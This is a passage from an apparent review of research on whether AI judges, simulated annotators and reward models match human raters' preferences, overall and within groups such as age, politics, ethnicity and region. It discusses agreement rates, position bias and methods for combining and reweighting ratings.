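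Part of the mismatch concerns ties. The researchers prompted the judges to choose a tie when uncertain, but GPT-5.4 chose a tie on fewer than 4% of the comparisons that people had called ties. The study does not measure how often two people gave the same answer to the same question, so the human ceiling is unknown and may be well below 100%. It must be above 50%, because a small model that the researchers trained on the human labels matched 55.8% of held-out labels for unlabelled advertisements. That model probably also learned some habits of these particular raters, since the researchers separated training and test data by conversation, not by person.

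### Different judges, different priorities

AI judges also disagree with each other on more ordinary comparisons, so the choice of model may affect whose preferences AI labels match. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. On average, two judges chose the same answer 74.0% of the time overall and 49.8% of the time on pairs the researchers selected because judges were divided.

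Cao and colleagues also asked the judges to compare each pair on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. Judges usually agreed on these even when they chose different winners. In one case, 19 judges compared two home workout plans. All 19 rated the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful, but the 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which was better overall. Agreement was lower on some important qualities. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

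The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. One version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. People may also weigh the qualities differently. Seven people who compared 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because the models disagreed, agreed with each other on 92.3% of judgments about individual qualities but on 62.1% of overall choices.

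The judges matched the datasets' own labels 66.5% of the time on average. Only some of those labels came from people, and the rest came from AI models or benchmark scoring rules, so this figure does not measure agreement with people. Learning new weights from the labels raised the average to 72.0% without changing the judge models. The same method could use labels from one group of people, and the weights would show which qualities that group values more than the judge does.

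### A single human rater is also a poor stand-in

Developers often collect only one human label per pair, and one person may represent the wider pool poorly. For the summaries, using the most common choice of three raters instead of one rater's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with raters more often than raters agree with each other. A judge model can reasonably replace one member of a known workforce if the aim is to predict that workforce's usual choice.

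In MT-bench, individual raters matched the human majority on 90% of first-question comparisons, excluding ties, while GPT-4 matched it on 85%. This does not show that a person is a better stand-in for the majority than GPT-4, because each rater's own vote counted toward that majority. If two raters agree 81% of the time and a split counts as half a match, each will match the "majority" on about 90% of pairs (0.81 + 0.19/2).

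A stronger reason to keep human labels is that, over many pairs, they record how people disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter answer in 1,000 similar pairs, and a different randomly chosen person labels each one. About 700 labels will favour the shorter answer and 300 the longer. The reward model's loss is then lowest when the shorter answer scores about 0.85 points higher, which reflects the split. If an AI judge always chooses the shorter answer, all 1,000 labels favour it, and training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Each of the judge's labels matches more people than a random person's label would on average, but the data no longer include the minority's preference.

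Graded AI labels could preserve a 70/30 split among people if the judge gave the shorter answer a probability near 0.7. Lee and colleagues trained on graded labels but rounded them before measuring agreement, so their 78% agreement does not show whether the probabilities resembled the division among people. Human labels can also underrepresent the minority. A majority vote of three random raters would favour the shorter answer in about 78% of these pairs instead of 70%, and labels from mostly graduate-student raters would reflect only the split among people like them.

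## Simulated annotators set against the people they stand for

Some researchers use simulated annotators, models prompted to stand in for human raters, to restore the disagreement that a single judge model leaves out. A simulated annotator may represent nobody in particular, or it may be given a description of a real person and prompted to choose as that person would. In tests against real people, simulated annotators have reproduced averages over many people well but predicted individual people's choices poorly.

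### A pool of models in place of a crowd

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap way to compare methods for training chatbots on preference labels. They created 13 simulated annotators, five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and in the number of worked examples. The researchers told GPT-4 to favour long answers in one prompt and short answers in another.

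The pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs. A crowdworker outside the vote agreed with it on 66%, so by this measure the pool was about as good as a person. But the researchers had screened the crowdworkers for agreement with their own labels. They tested 34 people on 25 pairs and hired the 16 who agreed with them most. Later they dismissed one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, and removed that person's labels. Random clicking would produce about the same level of agreement, so the dismissed worker may have been careless. Still, this kind of screening can remove people with unusual tastes, and it raises the agreement measured afterwards.

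For training, Dubois and colleagues also reversed a random 25% of the pool's labels. If an annotator agrees with people on a share $P$ of pairs, its expected agreement after the flips is

$$P' = 0.75P + 0.25(1 - P) = 0.25 + 0.5P$$

which lowers 65% to 57.5%. The researchers accepted this loss because cleaner labels gave a misleading picture of training. With crowdworkers' labels, pushing a chatbot harder toward high reward scores improved its answers at first and then made them worse. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the answers kept improving, so a researcher who relied on them would train for too long. The researchers tried several flip rates and chose 25% because it was the lowest that reproduced the decline.

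The added noise also brought the pool's inconsistency closer to the crowdworkers'. A crowdworker's label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time. This rate was 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the pool without label flips and 43% with them.

Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators and crowdworkers ranked chatbot training methods in nearly the same order. They trained chatbots by several methods, once with simulated labels and once with crowdworkers' labels. Simulated annotators then ranked the first set of chatbots, and crowdworkers ranked the second. The rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.98, or 0.94 without the ready-made models the researchers had added for comparison.

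The simulated annotators matched crowdworkers less well on the size of the gaps between chatbots, which a rank correlation ignores. Nine of the 13 annotators ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and the pool gave those two models' answers win rates about 9 points higher than crowdworkers did. Crowdworkers put the best chatbot trained in the study slightly ahead of ChatGPT, while the pool put ChatGPT well ahead.

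### How much people disagree, and who disagrees with whom

Random flips imitate how much people disagree, but not who disagrees with whom. Suppose that everyone in one group of raters prefers longer answers, but each rater picks the shorter one by mistake a quarter of the time. In a second group, three quarters of the raters always choose the longer answer and the rest always choose the shorter. In both groups, 75% of labels favour the longer answer and two randomly chosen raters agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A reward model trained on either set of labels would learn to score the longer answer about 1.1 points higher.

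A researcher can see the difference only by tracking individual raters across pairs. After ten pairs, a quarter of the second workforce has chosen the shorter answer every time, which almost nobody in the first workforce would do. If those raters are mostly from one age group or one country, a judge that favours long answers is consistently wrong about that group's preferences. AlpacaFarm resembles the first workforce because it flips labels with equal probability on every pair, so it cannot represent a group with its own consistent preferences.

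Some of the disagreement in the pool is consistent, because annotators that ran on the same model tended to agree with each other. But these groupings reflect differences between three OpenAI models, and Dubois and colleagues did not match them to any groups of people.

### 530 people and their simulated counterparts

Testing whether a model can stand in for particular people requires those people's own choices. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to participants in PRISM, a collection of preference ratings from 1,500 people who had also described their backgrounds and values. About two years later, 530 of them, born in 52 countries and living in 32, compared four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. The base version had no extra training. The pooled version learned from the preferences of PRISM participants in general, and the personalised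 version also learned from each participant's own ratings. The prompted version received a written description of the participant.

Each participant completed four rounds of conversation: one on any subject, one about their values, one on a controversial topic and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent the same opening message to all four models, continued the conversations for at least two minutes, and ranked the models.

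GPT-4o then simulated each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, a description they had written of their own values, and their statement of how an AI should behave. In one test, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In another, it received only the instructions for the round, held its own conversations with the four models, and then ranked them.

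Kirk and colleagues compared the results in 1,855 rounds. To measure aggregate accuracy, they used all the rankings together to estimate a score $w$ for each model, defined so that

$$\text{chance that model } i \text{ ranks first} = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4}$$

They did this separately for human and simulated rankings and correlated the two sets of scores. To measure individual accuracy, they used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, and tau counts how many of these pairs two rankings place in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

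$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and random rankings average 0.

| | GPT-4o reads the person's conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human model scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | |
| Average Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Correctly identifies the person's favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
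| Ranks the first-listed model best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% |
| Ranks the last-listed model best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% |

The human figures for tau and favourites measure self-consistency. Participants also rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the order implied by those ratings with each participant's explicit ranking. People gave both in the same sitting, so a repeat some weeks later would probably show lower consistency. That would narrow the gap to GPT-4o, but the gap is large. A tau of 0.22 means GPT-4o put 61% of pairs in the same order as the person, and a tau of 0.11 means 56%, compared with 50% for random rankings.

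The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are weaker evidence than they appear because they cover only four models. People clearly preferred the two versions trained on PRISM data to the other two, so a simulator that captures this one difference will have a high correlation. When given the participants' conversations, GPT-4o produced scores that correlated 0.99 with the human scores, even though it reversed the order of the top two models.

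### Right totals, wrong people

A simulator can reproduce a population's preferences exactly and still be wrong about most of its members. Suppose 100 people each have a favourite among four models, and the simulator assigns favourites in the right proportions but at random:

| Favourite | People | Simulated people | Expected correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 9 |
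| Model C | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Model D | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 30 |

The simulator assigns A to 16 (40%) of the 40 people who prefer it. Overall, it is right about 30 people and wrong about 70, although the human and simulated totals correlate perfectly.

The odds that Kirk and colleagues report in PRISM-X imply that people ranked the personalised version first in about 33% of rounds, the pooled version in 31%, the base version in 20% and the prompted version in 16%. Guessing at random in those proportions would identify the favourite about 27% of the time. Always choosing the personalised version would be right about 33% of the time, as often as GPT-4o was after holding its own conversations. If the same odds also decide the lower places, predicting the same ranking for everyone would produce an average tau of about 0.22, matching GPT-4o's better result. That fixed ranking depends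 on the overall human order, which GPT-4o did not have in advance. Still, the comparison suggests GPT-4o's predictions captured little about individuals, except perhaps their favourites when it could read what they had actually written.

Neither aggregate nor individual accuracy shows how well a simulator represents groups. Suppose 50 of 100 people are under 40, and 10 of these 50 prefer model A, compared with 30 of the 50 older people. A simulator that assigns A to 20 people in each group gets the total right but makes the two groups look identical. Another simulator might assign A to 10 younger and 30 older people, which matches both groups, but get many individuals wrong. Researchers have to compare human and simulated preferences within each group to tell these cases apart.

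Kirk and colleagues report the simulator's accuracy by type of conversation, but not by demographic group. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it did better on values and emotional wellbeing than on free topics. When it read the participants' conversations, the topic made no clear difference. The researchers are releasing the simulated rankings together with the human ones, so others could compare groups, but they could reliably detect only large differences. With 336 White and 50 Black participants, for example, the difference in accuracy would have to be about 11 points or more, even if every round counted as independent.

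### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Position bias helps explain why GPT-4o's aggregate results were so much better than its individual ones. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model best more than six times as often as the last-listed one, whereas people slightly favored the last position. The researchers shuffled the order of the models in every round, so the bias cancels out in the overall scores but still distorts each individual ranking. Averaging GPT-4o's rankings over several orders, as Lee and colleagues did with pairs of answers, would probably improve its individual accuracy somewhat.

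The aggregate results also benefit from preferences that people and GPT-4o share. Both tended to prefer longer and more specific answers, and answers that flattered the user or readily agreed with them. Training on PRISM preferences had strengthened all these traits, so a simulator that favors them will rank the trained models highly, whichever person it is meant to represent.

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it also raised different topics. People discussed abortion, immigration to the UK, and Israel and Palestine, while their simulated counterparts favoured general policy questions such as universal basic income and remote work. Messages from different simulated people were much more alike than those from different real people, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. The simulated people also praised and agreed with the models more, averaging 3.4 on a 10-point scale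 graded by another AI model, compared with 1.2 for real people.

Because of these differences, the models gave simulated people more specific and more opinionated answers, so GPT-4o was partly ranking behaviour that the real people had not seen. Starting each conversation with the participant's real opening message did not help, and GPT-4o still identified the favourite only about 32% of the time.

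GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their method as relatively naive. A newer model might choose more varied topics and be less sensitive to order. Whether it could predict individuals much better depends on how much a person's profile reveals about their preferences.

### How much a profile reveals

PRISM-X does not separate what GPT-4o learned from the profiles from what any judge would notice. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested judges with and without profiles on pairs of answers from the original PRISM data. The judge had to predict which answer a participant had rated higher. With nine details, including age, sex, race, country and religion, GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time. Without them, accuracy was 68.5%. (A caption attributes this comparison to another model, Command R+, but the figures with profiles match GPT-4's.)

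The profile therefore added about four points, and even that may overstate its value. When GPT-4 received only the participant's religion, its accuracy was 72.7%, the same as with all nine details. The fuller profile did help Command R+, raising its accuracy from 67.1% to 71.9%. Dong and colleagues explain that one answer in a PRISM pair was often so much better that the choice was clear whoever the participant was. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, whereas PRISM-X compared versions of a single model family. Smaller differences in quality may be one reason GPT-4o ordered only 61% of PRISM-X pairs correctly.

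Dong and colleagues also had judges state their certainty from 1 to 100. GPT-4 gave a certainty of at least 80 on only 120 of 991 pairs, and was right on 90.8% of those. When the profile contained only religion, its accuracy on high-certainty pairs was still 88.0%. High certainty therefore seems to reflect that one answer is clearly better more than that the profile is informative. A developer who keeps only high-certainty pairs gets more accurate labels but loses many of the pairs on which groups might disagree.

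In another test, people given the same information did about as well as GPT-4. Thirty American crowdworkers read profiles of survey respondents and guessed their answers to two-option opinion questions. The majority of three crowdworkers was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. These were survey answers rather than preferences between AI answers, but the result suggests that the profiles contain too little information. A stronger model can't infer tastes that demographic details don't reveal. The PRISM-X profiles also included people's own accounts of what they wanted from an AI, and GPT-4o's predictions were still poor.

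### How much a rater's past choices reveal

A rater's earlier choices are more direct evidence of their tastes. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 professional annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies for harmlessness or helpfulness. They could choose either reply or "neutral". Afterwards, each rater watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. Four models then used between one and eight of a rater's past judgments to predict that rater's labels on other pairs. Some prompts also included the spoken reasons or a log of the rater's clicks and scrolling.

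| What the model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples from the rater | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past labels | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past labels and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past labels and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past labels, log and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Eight past labels with reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet only | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| No model: always guess the rater's most common label | 49.9% | 46.8% |

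Except in the last two rows, the figures are averages over the four models and, where the models saw examples, over the different numbers of examples. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The largest gain was 9.9 points on harmlessness, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 48.2% without examples to 58.1% with eight past labels and the reasons for them. Past labels alone added much less on average. Raters took less than a minute to judge a pair but about five minutes to explain the judgment. The 9.9-point gain was the best of 64 combinations of model, type of example and number of examples, so it may be partly due to luck. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three combinations differed significantly from the same model without examples on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

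Some of the gain probably comes from learning how often a rater chooses "neutral", rather than which replies they like. Without examples, the models chose "neutral" on at most 4% of pairs, while raters chose it on 44% of harmlessness pairs and 31% of helpfulness pairs. Averaged over all 64 combinations, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the rater's most common label.

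But the models did learn something about individuals. He, Qi and colleagues found that predictions based on a rater's own examples were more accurate than predictions based on other raters' examples, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness.

The models predicted a rater's labels less accurately the more often that rater disagreed with the majority of the other raters, with correlations of −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness. On the pairs where a rater disagreed with the majority, the models gave the rater's label 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, not much more often than random guessing would. Thirty-two raters from one in-house team are too few to compare groups. If the pattern holds more widely, though, simulated annotators will be least reliable for groups whose members often disagree with the majority.

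## How preferences between AI answers differ from group to group

The more often the majorities of two groups prefer different answers, the more a judge model's agreement with those groups can differ. Several studies that recorded raters' backgrounds along with their preferences give some idea of how often this happens. They found differences between groups, but also a great deal of disagreement within every group.

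### Whom the researchers asked

The PRISM data, which PRISM-X later built on, date from late 2023. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to hold six conversations each, some on any subject, some about their values and some on a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

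In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, in which each participant talked to two unnamed models at once about a subject of their choice. After at least three messages, the participant chose the better model or declared a tie.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes two projects. One surveyed nationally representative samples recruited by the polling firm YouGov, and everyone chose among prepared answers. The other, the Community Alignment dataset, contains the choices of hired raters. They are not a representative sample, but the dataset includes subsets of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

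The smallest study, *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025), reanalysed about 1,300 comparisons of advice on personal dilemmas, such as what to do when a relative asks for money and you have little yourself.

| Data | People | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations |
| YouGov survey | 15,000 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | four fixed answers to each of 20 prompts, out of 60 |
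| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the same five countries | 233,319 comparisons, each among four answers |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 in the US and UK, in 22 groups | conversations with 28 models |
| Dilemmas | about 200, mostly in the UK | answers from nine models to 100 dilemmas |

PRISM covers the most countries, but all its participants speak English. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer preference dataset, describes PRISM as leaning heavily toward the West.

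### Age, politics, ethnicity and region

Petrova and colleagues ranked the 28 HUMAINE models within each group and measured how far each model's rank differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. They did not compare raters by gender or education. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Older people declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, and the youngest group did so in 9.7%.

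All three researchers work at Prolific, which sells access to research participants and benefits if developers decide they need more varied raters. The researchers have released the data, so others can check the result.

Ranks can also make small differences look large. The researchers' statistical model gives the chance that a person prefers model A to model B as

$$p_A = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

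Here $\eta$ is A's advantage over B, which combines the overall difference in quality with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The parameter $\nu$ sets how often people declare a tie, and at 0.22 about 10% of comparisons between equally good models are ties. If $\eta$ is 0.05 for younger raters and −0.05 for older ones, younger raters choose A 47% of the time and B 43%, and older raters do the reverse. If several other models are about as good, A could rank several places higher among younger raters than among older ones. Yet a judge that always chose A would agree with younger raters only 4 or 5 points more often than with older ones.

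Conversation topics may also explain part of the age difference. HUMAINE participants picked their own topics, and in PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel. If one model gives better travel advice, it will rank higher among older people even if young people would judge the same conversations identically. A judge model reads the same conversation as the rater, so this kind of difference doesn't necessarily lower its agreement with either group.

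Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of each type of conversation, and still found large differences in model rankings between regions. Among the 21 models, one version of Mistral's model ranked seven places higher with participants in Africa than it did overall, and a version of Meta's Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia. But rankings from random samples of 100 participants were so noisy that no model clearly stood out among the top ten. The British and American samples account for at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving at most 900 across all other regions, so some of the regional differences are probably due to chance.

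Chance is an even bigger worry in the dilemma study. The rank of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B differed by up to seven places out of nine between British and American raters, but there were only 26 Americans. At the average of about six comparisons per person, they would have made roughly 20 for each model. Wang and colleagues suggest that British raters liked the model less because those raters were more empathetic, but the Americans have higher empathy scores in the study's table.

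Raters' empathy may affect their preferences more than their nationality does. Wang and colleagues used a questionnaire to divide raters at the median empathy score. The more empathetic half ranked Llama 3 70B in their top two, while raters as a whole ranked it fifth. The less empathetic half ranked Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Preference datasets rarely record traits like empathy, so a researcher who compares raters only by age or gender could miss these differences.

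### Most disagreement is within groups

Groups can differ slightly in their preferences while individuals disagree about equally often within and across groups. In the example with two age groups, 52.5% of younger raters and 47.5% of older raters prefer A when ties are excluded. Two younger raters picked at random disagree 49.9% of the time, and a younger and an older rater disagree 50.1% of the time. Knowing someone's age would hardly help to predict their choice, but reward models trained on the two groups' labels would still learn opposite preferences.

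In the YouGov survey, people within the same country differed in the values they preferred in AI answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts for everyday uses, such as travel recommendations, and prepared answers that expressed opposing values. Some pairs set religion and tradition against secular reasoning, and others set economic and physical security against individual autonomy. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on one of these scales, with 0.5 for a balanced answer. In all five countries the averages clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

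People in the same group also disagree when they rate single answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Agreement on toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. With agreement this low, none of these groups comes close to a shared view that an AI judge could match.

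Even the most popular model is not most people's favourite. In PRISM's American sample, the top model had about a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside three others chosen at random. If all four were equally good, that chance would be 25%.

### When all the answers express the same values

How much raters disagree in a dataset also depends on which answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the chatbot never writes the religious reply, nobody can choose it, and the two groups may appear to agree.

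The researchers gave the survey's prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the values in their answers. In English, nearly every model's answers favoured secular reasoning and individual autonomy. To estimate how many people this suits, they took the lowest average that any model reached on each scale and found that only 41% of Americans scored at least that high on both. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, as is usual, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one that stressed security 30% of the time.

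Asking the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues used this method for most of the answers in Community Alignment.

The effect on subgroup agreement could be large. Suppose the majorities of two groups disagree only on pairs that include a traditional answer, and on half of those. If 15% of pairs include one, the majorities disagree on 7.5% of all pairs. A judge that agrees with the first group on 90% of those disputed pairs will have an overall agreement rate 6 percentage points higher with that group than with the second. If 60% of pairs include a traditional answer, the gap is 24 points. A small gap on an ordinary dataset may therefore mean only that the chatbots that wrote its answers all write alike.

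Zhang and colleagues also had a GPT-4o judge relabel PRISM's opening messages, each time favouring the answer closer to a chosen value. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers hardly moved toward that value, winning about half of the judge's comparisons with models without this fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on answers written to be diverse won about 70–90% of the time. The labels followed the same rule in both cases, so the difference came from the answers.

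### AI judges and reward models compared with each group

In the dilemma study, human raters and a council of 20 language models ranked the same nine models. The human raters as a whole put Claude 3 Opus first, but the council put Qwen1.5-110B first, as the less empathetic raters tended to do. This hints that AI judges may share the preferences of less empathetic raters, but it is only one position in one ranking, and Qwen1.5-110B was itself a member of the council. It also does not show how often the council and each group chose the same answer.

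Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, made a much broader comparison, of seven open reward models with 60 groups of Americans. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. Yang gave a reward model each question with each possible answer and turned the scores into shares:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

where $r(q,c)$ is the score for answer $c$ to question $q$. Yang then compared these shares with the shares of each group who gave each answer. For answers in a natural order, such as "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", the measure of similarity was

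$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

averaged over the questions. $N$ is the number of answers, and $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that the shares would have to move for one distribution to become the other.

How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. The rankings were most consistent for income groups (0.91), followed by political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and much less consistent for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

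It would be a mistake to conclude that reward models prefer the answers of poorer Southerners. The similarity measure rewards a match in how divided opinion is, as well as in which answer is most popular. In this invented example, the reward model and both groups favour "agree":

| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Similarity to reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 40% | 30% | 30% | |
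| Divided group | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.95 |
| Nearly united group | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.70 |

By Yang's measure, the reward model is closer to the divided group, but its top answer, "agree", matches 80% of the united group and only 45% of the divided one. A reward model with weak preferences would score as similar to any group whose members are split. This could partly explain why people with strong political views ranked low.

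Yang also compared the reward models with PRISM participants, using a different distance measure because the answers have no natural order. Similarity to participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, and the groups' relative positions were again fairly consistent. This is closer to a test on chatbot preferences, but it still compares distributions, so it does not show what share of a group's choices a reward model would reproduce.

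Yang tried to make the reward models match particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer about the person's background. Most models matched the groups better without these additions. The seven models are old, since Yang collected most of the results in the third quarter of 2024.

Community Alignment is well suited to a direct test of subgroup agreement because it links choices to individual raters, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. A researcher could have a judge model choose among the same four answers and then calculate its agreement with each group, separately for the prompts on which the groups' favourites differ. The 2,582 prompts supply at least 25,820 labels. If every label were independent, Miller's formula implies that a researcher could detect a gap of about 2 points between two groups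 of equal size. Since each rater labelled many prompts, the smallest detectable gap would be larger.

### Training on one group's feedback

Ali and colleagues tested whether differences between raters persist after training. Each of their 1,095 participants rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a chatbot without safety training, so some were very offensive.

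After accounting for other traits, Ali and colleagues found that men considered the replies less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters found them more emotionally aware than White raters did. They describe these differences as 18%, 27% and 44% respectively, but the regression results in the extended version of the paper (2025) show that these are differences in odds. If White raters called half of the replies emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that Black raters did so for 59%. Seven of 70 such comparisons between groups were statistically significant, compared with the three or four expected by chance alone. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

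The researchers then fine-tuned seven small open models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o mini scored the fine-tuned models' answers.

| Feedback from | Compared with feedback from | Difference in the trained models' answers |
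|---|---|---|
| liberals | conservatives | 4.9 points more emotional awareness |
| White raters | Black raters | 4.6 points more emotional awareness |
| women | men | 3.5 points less toxicity |

These three figures are averages over the seven models on a 100-point scale, and all are statistically significant. The paper's introduction gives them as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4. Training on one group's view of toxicity did not noticeably change emotional awareness, or vice versa.

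The choice of raters affected the resulting chatbots, even though members of each group often disagreed with each other. The reason is less clear. If Black raters had given every reply one point more than White raters did, both groups would have ranked the replies the same way and supplied the same training pairs. The groups may have ranked some replies differently. Another possibility is that generous raters gave many replies the top mark, which left fewer differences for a model to learn from. In that case, feedback from Black raters would have taught the model the same preferences, but more weakly.

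### Whose standard the scorer applies

GPT-4o mini labelled which answers were emotionally aware or toxic, and its standard may be closer to some groups' than to others'. The better scores in the table for chatbots trained on feedback from liberals, White raters and women may therefore not mean that those chatbots are better. Suppose liberals prefer replies that name the user's feelings, while conservatives prefer calm practical advice. Chatbots trained on each group's feedback would learn the style that group prefers. If GPT-4o mini counts only naming feelings as emotional awareness, the chatbot trained on liberals' feedback will score higher, even if each group finds its own chatbot more understanding.

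Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's scores against those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. With so few answers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. The differences between chatbots could come from a consistent bias toward one group's standard, but not from random mistakes, which would tend to shrink them. The researchers do not report the experts' backgrounds, and experts who shared GPT-4o mini's bias would not have noticed it.

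In a fairer test, liberals and conservatives would each rate the answers of both chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote them. If both groups rated the same chatbot higher, that would be good evidence that the feedback it was trained on was better. If each group preferred the chatbot trained on its own feedback, the scores in the table would mostly reflect which group GPT-4o mini resembles.

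### How the ratings are combined

The treatment of conflicting ratings made more difference than the raters' gender. An average of about three people rated each reply, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings combined in five ways:

| Training data | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| every individual rating | −24.2 points |
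| average rating for each reply, rounded | −22.9 points |
| most common rating, with ties broken at random | −15.8 points |
| one rater's rating | −14.6 points |
| only replies on which all raters agreed | −3.9 points |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 50% more than taking a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data is a simpler explanation for some of the results. There were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies, and raters were unanimous on roughly 260 of the replies.

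Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per reply, so keeping raters' separate ratings cannot explain why averaging did better. When three raters use a five-point scale, they often choose three different ratings. A majority vote then amounts to picking one at random, while an average uses all three. The result is therefore a good reason to avoid majority votes on fine scales with few raters, but weaker evidence that training preserved the views of minority groups. Lower toxicity, as judged by GPT-4o mini, does not show that any particular group's view survived.

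The rating scale and the training method also affected the results. Reducing the five-point scale to two options cut the improvement from 24.2 to 19.8 points. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 2.0.

### Choosing and reweighting raters

A developer can respond to group differences by changing who supplies the labels. Kirk and colleagues simulated such changes with PRISM's British and American samples. They drew panels at random, let each panel choose the model it rated highest, and measured how well the rest of the population liked that model. Panels of 10 people made worse choices than panels of 100. Women and non-binary people tended to like the models chosen by all-male American panels less than those chosen by mixed panels.

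People could like a model more on average even if a minority liked it less. The population as a whole liked the models chosen by panels of 100 White Americans slightly better than those chosen by representative panels, but non-White people liked the White panels' choices less.

Developers who already have labels from an unbalanced workforce can reweight them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are aged 55 or over, while the population's share is 35%. Each older rater's labels would count 3.5 times and each younger rater's 0.72 times. The price is precision, because the result depends heavily on a few people. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted raters that would be as informative:

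$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of rater $i$. Here it comes to about 590 instead of 1,000.

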